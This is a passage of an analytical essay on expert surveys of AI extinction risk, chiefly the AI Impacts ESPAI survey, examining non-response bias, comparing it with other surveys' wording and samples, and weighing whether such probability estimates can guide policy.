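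Response rates vary a good deal among surveys on similar subjects. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues got answers from 524 of 2,652 machine learning researchers, or 20%. In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues got answers from 327 of 6,323 computational linguists, or 5%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of expert opinion on AI's dangers, reports 163 completed surveys from 826 tracked invitations, also 20%, although its organisers found some of the invitees through colleagues' recommendations. ESPAI's response rate is ordinary for such surveys, but the others could be biased too.

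### Refusing, dropping out and skipping

A researcher can be missing from a result because they never started the survey, left partway through or skipped the question.

Only 149 of the 738 people who took part in the 2022 survey answered the general question, mostly because AI Impacts showed it to only a random part of the sample. According to Grace and colleagues, over 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it, so no more than about 16 people can have seen the general question and skipped it.

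In 2023 respondents had to answer the outcome-list question to continue the survey. This prevented bias from people skipping the question, with the small drawback that people with no opinion also had to enter numbers.

Participants dropped out at a much higher rate in 2022 than in 2023. In 2022, 536 of the 738 participants (73%) finished the survey, compared with 2,650 of 2,778 (95%) in 2023. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace considers a worst case for 2023 and finds that the median would still have been 5% if the 5% who dropped out were the least worried participants and the least worried 5% of those who remained had skipped the direct question about extinction.

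Her calculation doesn't cover 2022, when 559 people answered the outcome-list question. If everyone was due to get it, as in 2023, then 179 participants, or 24%, left before answering. Their leaving could help explain why the share giving "extremely bad" at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. If all 179 had stayed and only a quarter of them had given at least 10%, the 2022 share would have been about 42%, and more than half of the fall would disappear.

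This explanation is doubtful. The general question comes at the end of the survey, so drop-out should have raised its answers at least as much. But its mean was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2023.

Grace and colleagues report that 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey left without answering anything. Visitors could see three pages before the survey required an answer, and only the third mentioned human extinction. Grace thinks many had probably left before reaching it. Even if all 492 saw the third page, their answers would have lowered the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome below 5% only if more than nine in ten of them had given it less than a 5% chance.

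For 2024, Portfolio reports 1,489 answers to the three direct questions from 1,580 respondents, so about 6% are missing. The median was very close to falling below 10%, and including the 91 missing people would have brought it below if about two thirds of them had given less than 10%.

By far the largest group is the people who never started. In 2023, about 15,200 researchers with working email addresses didn't open the survey.

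### How far the silent majority could move the median

In January 2024, critics raised concerns about non-response bias in the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 results. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked one of them to estimate the size of the bias numerically. Arithmetic can't determine that number, but it can show how large the bias would have to be to matter.

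Let *r* be the response rate, *s* the share of respondents who gave at least some threshold, such as 5%, and *n* the share of non-respondents who would have done so. The share among everyone invited is

*rs* + (1 − *r*)*n*.

In 2023, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least a 5% chance. The response rate was 15%, so this group makes up about 9% of those invited (0.15 × 0.58). If no non-respondent would have given 5% or more, the share among everyone invited is 9%. If all of them would have, it is 94%, because non-respondents add another 85%. Neither extreme is believable, but ruling out any value in between requires an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

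The median is at least 5% as long as half of all those invited would give at least 5%. The share of non-respondents needed for this is

(0.50 − 0.087) / 0.85 ≈ 0.49.

Even if respondents were about nine percentage points more likely than non-respondents to give an answer of at least 5%, the median for both groups combined would still be at least 5%.

The same calculation for 2024 uses the general, control and 100-year questions together, where 51% gave at least 10%.

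| | 2023, outcome-list question | 2024, three direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Respondents at or above the median | 58% | 51% |
| Lowest possible share of all invited | 9% | 5% |
| Highest possible share of all invited | 94% | 95% |
| Share of non-respondents needed to keep the median | 49% | 49.9% |
| Difference the median can withstand | 9 points | 1 point |

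The 2024 median is far more fragile, mainly because the share of respondents at or above it (*s*) is closer to half. The lower response rate (*r*) matters less. The difference between respondents and non-respondents that a median can withstand is (*s* − 0.5) / (1 − *r*). Even if half of the invited researchers had replied in 2024, with 51% of them giving at least 10%, the margin would have been only two points.

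If exactly half of the researchers invited in 2023 would have given at least 5%, about 17.4% of that half and 12.6% of the other half would have had to reply to produce the survey's 58%. That difference is possible but would need some explanation. In 2024, an evenly divided field could have produced the published 51% if 10.2% of the more worried half and 9.8% of the less worried half had replied, a difference so small that hardly any survey could rule it out.

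If the 2024 median fell below 10%, it would probably be at or near 5%, because so few respondents choose a number in between. Non-response could easily have raised the median from 5% to 10%, but only a much larger bias would push it below 5%.

### Hiding the topic and paying for answers

AI Impacts tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they replied. The invitation didn't mention risk. The team announced the survey in advance, invited questions, discussed concerns with researchers who wrote back, and sent at least four reminders.

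The Harvard study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, suggests why hiding a survey's topic matters. It surveyed people who had chosen to attend an event about existential risk from AI. Before the event, their median answer to the adapted general question was in the 40–60% range, and their mean was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among ESPAI respondents. The study lists self-selection as one likely cause of the higher estimates, along with differences in the population, wording, answer format and date. A survey advertised as being about extinction might attract similar respondents.

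AI Impacts couldn't hide the topic completely. Its emails named some of the team and their institutions and linked to earlier editions, which had received a lot of press coverage. A researcher who recognised the survey could guess that it would ask about extinction. Grace thinks few did. In 2024 only four respondents mentioned her name in their comments, and two of those said they were familiar with her. But this is weak evidence about non-respondents, because anyone who recognised the survey and stayed away left no comments.

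An informal trial in 2022 is more useful. Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for warning about AI. All the combinations got response rates of 8% or 9% before the later reminders. She changed other parts of the emails at the same time and sent some versions to very few people, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. It also couldn't show whether a logo attracted worried researchers and put off an equal number of unworried ones, which would change the survey's results without changing the response rate.

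Reminders roughly doubled the response rate that year, to about 17%. People who answer only after several reminders are probably more like non-respondents than people who answer on the first day, so comparing late answers with early ones would be an easy test for non-response bias. Grace and colleagues don't report this comparison. If the late answers were much lower, the true median would probably be lower than the reported one.

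The $50 payment should help because it gives people a reason to answer even if the subject bores them. But it attracts some people more than others, and a well-paid engineer at a technology company may not spend 15 minutes on the survey for $50.

A critic in the forum discussion suggested inviting a random sample of about 4,000 people and paying perhaps $100 per reply. By the critic's estimate, AI Impacts had spent $138,000 on payments in 2023. The same money would buy about 1,380 replies, a response rate of about 35%. Fewer replies would make the results noisier, but 1,380 is plenty, and chance errors are easier to estimate than bias. If 58% still gave an answer of at least 5%, the margin of error for 2023 would grow only from nine points to twelve. The greater benefit would be learning whether people who needed more money to take part gave different answers.

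Grace suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 to estimate the effect. In the 2023 pilot, AI Impacts offered payment to one group of about 1,000 people and not to another, but the pilot was too small to estimate it. With 150 answers from each group, the difference between their shares would have had a standard error of nearly six percentage points.

### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

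Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who answered the 2023 survey and 589 who didn't. They compared gender, region, citations, the year people started their PhDs, and whether they worked in industry or academia. The largest differences are below, with what respondents in each group said about extinction risk.

| Group | Participation | Views among respondents |
|---|---|---|
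| People in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Median of 5% on the direct questions, the same as in academia |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
| People with over 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as average | 59% gave "extremely bad" at least 5%, against 58% overall |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as average | Median of 10% on the direct questions for those who studied there, against 5% for Europe and North America |

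None of these imbalances could have changed the 2023 median much. Only about one in ten of the researchers were women, so even if the share of women who answered at least 5% had been 20 points lower than the share of men, correcting the imbalance would have lowered the overall share by about half a point. More answers from Asia would probably have raised the estimates.

Experience may matter more than the citation figures suggest. Among respondents who had worked in their field for at least five years, 54% gave "extremely bad" at least a 5% chance. The share fell to 51% for those with at least ten years and 48% for those with at least twenty, so the median for the twenty-year group must have been below 5%. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority made little difference, which is fair for citations but less so for time in the field. They don't give the size of each group, and half of all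 respondents had worked in their area for five years or less, so the twenty-year group may be small.

Critics reply that such comparisons can't show whether respondents and non-respondents hold different opinions. Two professors of the same age, sex, nationality and fame can disagree completely about extinction, and if the sceptical one deletes the invitation, checking public records won't reveal that a sceptic is missing. Grace and colleagues found that most demographic characteristics had no significant association with people's answers about HLMI. Demographic imbalances are therefore less harmful, but a sample could also match the field on every characteristic and still have the wrong mix of opinions.

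The demographic figures also suggest how large a difference is realistic. For the true median in 2023 to be below 5%, people who would give less than 5% would have to be no more than about 82% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The gaps for women and people in industry are larger than that. Opinion about extinction may influence whether someone answers a vaguely worded email less than their job does, but a gap of this size is not far-fetched.

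Some researchers do decline because of their opinions, as Thomas Dietterich did after reading the questions. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they weren't taking part. Only 12 of the many thousands who didn't reply used it. Two of them mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, which were that it would feed campaigns for slower AI development and draw attention away from systemic dangers to distant ones. People with these objections seem more likely to have given low answers on extinction risk than high ones.

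Grace thinks this tiny poll could suggest that something like 10% of non-respondents decline because of their opinions, but she considers that unlikely and says it would have only a small effect anyway. She is right about the effect on the 2023 median. If 10% of non-respondents had declined for that reason, all of them would have given less than 5%, and the rest were like the respondents, the share giving at least 5% would have fallen from 58% to 53%. It would have taken about 16% of non-respondents to bring the median below 5%. In 2024, however, 10% would have been more than enough to bring the median below 10%, because the share giving at least 10% would have fallen from 51% to 46%.

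Bias in who answers could make researchers look either more or less worried than they are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. These researchers might give low answers on extinction because they expect enormous benefits from AI, or high ones because they expect very powerful systems.

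### People who had hardly thought about it

Grace's strongest evidence against bias comes from the respondents with the least interest in the subject. The 2023 survey asked how much thought people had given to "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". The two lowest options were "very little", with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", and "a little", for people who had come across the subject in conversation a few times. Respondents who chose either option gave a median answer of 5% on the direct extinction questions, the same as the median for all respondents.

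These people probably didn't take the survey to warn the world about AI, and most had probably never heard of AI Impacts. The number of enthusiasts who took part alongside them doesn't matter for the 5% median, because if at least half of the people in every group give 5% or more, at least half of any mixture of those groups will too. With non-respondents included, the median could be below 5% only if they were less worried than respondents who had thought about the subject the same amount.

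A researcher who has hardly thought about superhuman machines may ignore the survey because the idea seems absurd, while an equally uninformed colleague may answer because it seems intriguing. This bias is narrower than the one that would arise if many activists responded, and it seems less likely to be large, particularly since the invitation mentioned only AI progress.

AI safety researchers were probably more eager than others to take part. Grace says a few wrote to make sure their colleagues had received an invitation. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts, for which the survey's example was having a particular interest in the subject. Even if all of them gave "extremely bad" at least a 5% chance, 53% of the other respondents would have done so too.

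The group with firm opinions was much larger, however. Grace and colleagues count 1,113 people who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal", about 41% of those who answered the outcome-list question. The survey described "a lot" as enough thought to have one's own views. This group's median answer to the direct extinction questions was 9%. If people like these were more likely to reply, they would have raised the mean and the share giving at least 10%, but the median would still have been 5%.

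This matters more for the 2024 median of 10%. In 2023, respondents who had thought little about the subject had a median of 5%, so their answers don't show that the 2024 median would stay at 10% if more people like them had responded. AI Impacts would need to show that the 2024 respondents who had thought little about the subject also had a median of 10%.

These respondents had the least reason to join the survey to promote an opinion, but they had also spent the least time forming one. So although their answers are good evidence that campaigners didn't produce the 5% median, they are rather poor evidence that 5% is a well-considered estimate.

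### Researchers at the leading AI companies

AI Impacts builds its invitation list from published papers, so it misses people who don't publish. According to Portfolio, the team behind the 2024 results warns that researchers at frontier companies, which build the most advanced AI systems, are probably under-represented. These companies have published less and less at the six venues in recent years.

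Better reminders or larger payments wouldn't solve this problem, because AI Impacts did not invite these researchers. Their absence adds to the low participation of industry researchers in 2023, who were on the list but answered less often than academics. The calculations above cover only the people AI Impacts wrote to, so they don't account for researchers who were never invited.

The possible effect of missing researchers depends on how many there are. If the survey missed 10% of the field, including them could have put the 2023 share giving "extremely bad" at least a 5% chance anywhere from 52% to 62%, so the median would have stayed at 5% or more. The 2024 share giving at least a 10% chance could have been anywhere from 46% to 56%, so the missing researchers alone could have determined whether the median reached 10%.

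The similar medians for industry and academia don't show whether people building the largest models would give higher or lower estimates than other researchers, because industry also includes banks, chip makers and small start-ups. People building those models may know more about their dangers than researchers elsewhere, or have a stronger financial reason to play them down.

Public statements by company staff can't fill the gap. SMARTmania reports that Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented and that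 those who agreed were mainly people with something to say. Palisade's approach, unlike ESPAI's invitation, gave people with strong opinions about the danger an obvious reason to take part.

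## Other surveys that put the question differently

Researchers outside AI Impacts have also asked experts about an AI catastrophe, and the typical answers range from well under 1% to about 50%. Most of these surveys differ from ESPAI in both their questions and their respondents, so the spread doesn't prove that wording controls the result. Only a few comparisons hold one of the two constant.

The closest match is a 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler et al., 2022), that reused the outcome-list question. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) asked language technology researchers whether they agreed with a statement about catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) also measured agreement, mostly among authors from the NeurIPS conference.

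Several newer surveys date from 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives estimates from a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts, and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises their answers. In February, 59 people who lead or shape work on existential risk gave estimates before a summit.

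| Survey | Who answered | Event | Time limit | Answer format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI outcome list, 2023 | 2,704 machine learning authors | "Extremely bad" result of HLMI | None | 100% divided among five outcomes | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| ESPAI 100-year question, 2023 | 655 machine learning authors | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | Percentage | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
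| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 373 machine learning authors | "Extremely bad" result of HLMI | None | 100% divided among five outcomes | Median 2%, mean 7% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 327 language-technology researchers | Catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | This century | Agreement that it is plausible | 36% agreed |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters; AI experts; general existential-risk experts | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Percentage | Medians 0.38%; 3%; 4.75% |
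| Field | 111 AI researchers, engineers and students | Catastrophic risks in general | None | Five-point agreement scale | 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, late 2025 | 272 AI experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or similar | Five years | Probabilities for five levels of severity | Mean 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities |
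| Existential-risk leaders, February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Percentage | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, March 2026 | 89 people at a Harvard event | Extinction or similar disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | None | Seven ranges | Median 40–60% before the event |
| *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, May–June 2026 | Panel of AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Percentage, for slow and rapid AI progress | Medians 2% and 10% |
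| Svenska Dagbladet, 2026 | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction or comparable loss of control | 2050 | Estimates and comments | Highest answers 60–80% |

### The outcome list in 2019

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2016 and 2022, and kept its list of five outcomes. Their median probability for "extremely bad" was 2%, while AI Impacts found 5% in both years. The means were 9% in 2016, 7% in 2019 and 14% in 2022.

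The low median is unlikely to be due to chance. At least half of the 373 respondents must have given 2% or less, whereas only 42% of ESPAI respondents gave less than 5% in 2023. The share below 5% was therefore at least eight percentage points higher than in ESPAI, a difference of nearly three standard errors.

The definition of HLMI may have contributed. Most respondents in the 2019 survey read that HLMI means machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. ESPAI's definition requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the 2019 survey's weaker machines might have seemed less dangerous.

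Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, using the original definition of HLMI. Their expectations of how good or bad HLMI would be overall didn't differ significantly from those of people given the newer definition. This is a weak test, because at most 84 people got the old definition and the assignment wasn't random. An overall score can also stay the same when the probability of the worst outcome changes.

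Even so, this is the most informative comparison between ESPAI and an outside survey. If opinions changed, researchers became less worried after 2016 and more worried again by 2022, a shift that doesn't show in ESPAI's unchanged median. Zhang and colleagues combined the two groups when they analysed this question, so their article doesn't show whether the people surveyed in 2016 had changed their minds.

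The 2019 survey also repeated ESPAI's experiment on arrival dates. Respondents who received fixed probabilities gave much earlier dates for HLMI than those who received fixed years. Zhang and colleagues describe the difference as 57%, but their coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale and corresponds to about 43%. ESPAI's fall from 34 years to 17 in 2023 was similar in size. Comparing two groups within the same survey gives much better evidence of a wording effect than the difference between 2% and 5%.

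### Why "plausible" can't be turned into a percentage

Michael and colleagues asked whether it is plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of the respondents who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed.

A person agrees if their probability of a catastrophe is at least as high as the lowest probability they would call "plausible". The survey measured neither number, so the result doesn't mean that respondents put the risk at 36%, or that 36% of them thought a catastrophe likely.

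Suppose every respondent thinks the risk is 1%, but only 36% of them call a 1% risk plausible. Then 36% agree, and the average probability is 1%. If instead 36% of respondents think the risk is 50% and everyone else thinks it is zero, 36% still agree, but the average probability is 18%.

A comparison with ESPAI doesn't settle which is closer to the truth. AI Impacts ran its 2022 survey at almost the same time, and 48% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance. If language-technology researchers held the same views, some of them must have thought a catastrophe had at least a 10% chance and still declined to call it plausible. But they may have been less worried. Michael and colleagues also recruited differently, by advertising widely rather than writing to everyone on a list, and 37% of their respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter.

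The 36% figure excludes respondents who called the question ill-posed, felt too poorly informed to answer or preferred not to say. Those answers made up less than 20% of responses to every question, so at least about 29% of all respondents agreed.

Some respondents complained that "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong a comparison and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% underestimates how many are seriously concerned about negative effects of AI. That conclusion is reasonable for harm in general but doesn't follow for extinction, because a nuclear war could leave many survivors.

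Field's survey could support a headline about widespread worry or widespread doubt, depending on which statement the writer chose. Of the 111 respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both. Those answers aren't necessarily inconsistent, since a risk can be smaller than people claim and still deserve attention.

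### One panel, very different events

The same experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel give very different probabilities for different events. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the median probability by 2050 is 1% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

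The two questions are about different events, so the difference in answers isn't a framing effect. But a figure labeled only "experts on AI catastrophe" could be anything from 1% to 62%.

The panel also gave higher probabilities for later deadlines. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave the larger catastrophe a 1% chance by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. ESPAI's median in 2023 was 5% with or without a 100-year limit. Unlike ESPAI respondents, panel members presumably saw the dates together, so they could easily notice that a later deadline calls for a higher answer.

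The assumption about AI progress also made a large difference. The median estimate by 2100 was 2% in the slow scenario, where AI remains a capable assistant, and 10% in the rapid one, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. ESPAI's direct extinction questions don't specify how fast AI will progress, so respondents have to make their own assumptions. Two researchers who agree about the risk in each scenario could still give different answers because they expect different rates of progress.

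*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* contains much higher figures for a much nearer date. It is a Delphi study, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. The experts gave, on average, a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophic outcome by late 2030. They put the chance at 10% or higher for 18 of the 24 risks listed.

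However, a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so the results are easier to compare with the panel's 62% than with any estimate of extinction. According to the study, small changes to its definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line.

The answer format may have raised these figures as well. The experts gave probabilities for five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, so an even split would put 20% on the worst. The average for dangerous capabilities was close to that, although the averages for most of the other risks in the study were probably lower.

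It is also hard to combine the 24 answers. If the risks were independent, with 18 of them at 10% and six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.89.

The risks overlap, so the experts' answers don't commit them to 89%. Still, support theory suggests that a single question about any AI catastrophe might have produced a lower estimate than the 24 questions about named dangers imply.

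### The same question put to different people

Wording can't explain why groups disagree when they answer the same question. The Harvard study gives an example from outside ESPAI, based on a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Pollsters and students later used the statement as a survey question. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it, but about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Before the talk began, 93% of the people who came to the Harvard event in 2026 agreed.

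Some of these differences may reflect when each group was surveyed, but worry would have had to fall sharply in a year to explain why the undergraduates agreed so much less than the voters. The three groups also differ enough that treating any one of them as "the public" could be misleading.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among people who study existential risk more generally. The highest median was more than twelve times the lowest, even though everyone had the same deadline and the same definition of extinction (fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive).

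AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) raises doubts about how the tournament chose its AI experts, because Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts was invited as one although he wasn't one. A single mistaken invitation doesn't show that the sample was poor, but it makes the 3% harder to interpret as the view of people who build AI.

Superforecasters do seem to take AI risk seriously in general. In the 2026 panel, they gave a median 70% chance of an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. The panel and the tournament took place four years apart and may have included different superforecasters. But together they suggest that superforecasters and experts disagree mainly about whether serious harm from AI could grow into extinction, and much less about whether such harm will occur.

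The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 25% among the existential-risk leaders who answered in February 2026 and 5% in ESPAI. The leaders' question covered the next 74 years, and ESPAI's covered the next 100. The leaders' question also didn't require disempowerment to be as severe as extinction, which could have raised their answers. They answered more than two years later, although ESPAI's mean for the general question rose by only about two points between 2023 and 2024. The gap is probably mainly due to who answered, since people who think a risk is large are more likely to make it their career.

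### Does knowing more about AI safety make people more worried?

Field found that the respondents least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned. One of these ideas is instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of it. In the detailed results, 37% knew at least a little about it, so the 21% seems to be the share who knew it fairly well or better.

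Asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. All three groups saw the same wording, so this is good evidence that they disagreed, but only about ten safety researchers took part and most of them came from a single fellowship programme.

The link between familiarity and concern may arise because reading about AI safety persuades people that the danger is real, or because people who are already worried are more willing to read about it. In ESPAI, the median was also higher among respondents who had thought more about the subject, and the cause is just as uncertain.

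The Harvard event gives some evidence that hearing the arguments can raise estimates. The audience answered the same question before and after about an hour of talk and discussion, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. This 6.4-point rise is twice the 3.2-point difference between the means for ESPAI's general and control questions in 2023. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, answers rose by an average of 12 points and nobody gave a lower answer. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their answers and none raised them.

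The study had no comparison group, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the study. It is also unclear how long the change lasted. Before the event, people who knew more about the arguments did not give significantly higher estimates, which differs from Field's result.

### Comparisons that change too much

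The gap between the Harvard audience's estimates before the talk and ESPAI's answers to the general question is much less informative, because the Harvard organisers told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. ESPAI respondents could assume that governments would step in, which gave them a reason to give lower estimates.

Coding each range in the list as its midpoint also distorted the Harvard mean slightly. For example, an answer of exactly 5% would count as 12.5%. But this can shift any answer by at most 10 points, and the two means are 34 points apart. The two surveys don't separate the effect of the added assumption from the effect of the audience's interest in the subject.

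The tournament's figure for AI experts was 3%, compared with 5% in ESPAI. The tournament left out disempowerment, which would be expected to lower its figure. But its experts also had an earlier deadline, spent months debating with forecasters, and weren't a sample of conference authors. Any of these differences could account for two percentage points, so the comparison doesn't show that three fifths of the ESPAI figure is for literal extinction.

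The panel's 10% by 2100 in a world of rapid progress is the same number as ESPAI's 2024 median, but the two questions cover different events, and neither includes everything in the other. The panel's question covers a disaster that kills a billion people and leaves the rest free to recover, which ESPAI's excludes. Only ESPAI's covers a peaceful and permanent loss of human control.

Kauk put ESPAI's general question, word for word, to language models, which gave 10%. The models had to answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and add a lower and an upper bound. Their training data may well include articles about the ESPAI results, so their answers aren't an independent check on what researchers think.

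In a survey reported in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The survey didn't produce a probability, and someone could take that position because they think extinction is likely, because they think even a 1% chance is too high, or because they are worried about something else.

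Svenska Dagbladet's definition is close to ESPAI's, but it replaces disempowerment with "loss of human control over the future" and sets a deadline of 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University gave the highest estimates, between 60% and 80%. Three people out of 50 is 6%, roughly the share of ESPAI respondents who gave 70% or more on the general question in 2023. The Swedish deadline is much tighter, so the professors' answers are more pessimistic than the same numbers would be in ESPAI, but three colleagues at one university are too small and narrow a sample for comparing countries.

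Omni also describes respondents who thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and others who thought nobody knows enough to estimate the risk.

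## Whether the medians are evidence of risk

If the Nordic respondents who thought nobody can estimate the risk are right, the ESPAI medians could accurately describe researchers' opinions and still be useless for estimating the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, seems to agree with them but gives a number anyway. He told the BBC in September 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, but that 10% did not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

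### No past cases and no tested theory

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) look for a method that could justify such an estimate to a sceptic, and find none.

The usual way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, whom forecasters call a reference class. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether superintelligent AI is possible and whether people would lose control of it.

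Another method is to derive the probability from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid impact because they have records of thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has comparable equations for technology and government. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than anything in asteroid modelling, and it has no bearing on whether people could control such an AI.

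That leaves personal judgement. People often trust a forecaster who gives no reasons but has been right before, so Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether a track record could justify relying on such judgements. They imagine two forecasters who know the exact probability of every event they judge. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1% and so overstates every smaller risk. Using the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading probability forecasts, they calculate that showing the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts.

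That enormous figure depends on how they set up the comparison. Their two forecasters judge different events, so luck in who gets which events swamps the small difference in skill. If both judged the same events, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%. A cruder check needs even fewer. If 300 unrelated events each had a 1% chance of happening, the chance that none of them happened would be

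0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so a forecaster who says 1% three hundred times and never sees the event happen has probably been guessing too high. Exaggerated small risks are therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor claim, provided there are a few hundred comparable events to forecast. For human extinction there are none, which is the reference-class problem again.

Waiting for the outcome won't help much either. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could prove them wrong. Even if AI had a 5% chance of destroying humanity this century, humanity would probably survive, and survivors in 2100 would have almost no way of telling whether the 5% had been accurate or far too high. But the objection applies equally to an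 estimate of one in a million, so it doesn't favour low estimates over high ones.

### Making policy without reliable numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor call surveys that simply average researchers' estimates "misinformative" and think policymakers should ignore them. They argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that a guess without reasons isn't one. They prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk from AI turned out to be negligible.

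In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace agrees with part of this. She sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, would prefer trustworthy quantitative models if they existed, and thinks more analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers. But she argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because whether they restrict AI companies or let them develop AI freely, they are betting on how much harm it will do. She would often rather rely on the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than on the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

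Grace is right that ignoring the survey doesn't make a policy neutral, but it doesn't follow that machine learning researchers are the best people to ask, or that their numbers add anything to the reasons they give. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends the numbers more directly in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, arguing that giving probabilities for rare or unique events is useful in general and can be useful for policy.

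In a related comment, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how the two can be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk if nobody can estimate that risk. The essay puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. But that is a political principle, and someone who thinks companies are endangering everyone else could reasonably put the burden on the companies.

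*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that a 20% forecast of an event doesn't show whether a particular action would change its probability. Even an accurate median is therefore not enough for a government deciding whether to regulate AI. ESPAI's extinction questions don't specify what anyone will do about the danger, so a researcher may answer 5% because they expect strict regulation, but would answer 30% if they expected none. It would then be a mistake to cite the 5% as a reason not to regulate.

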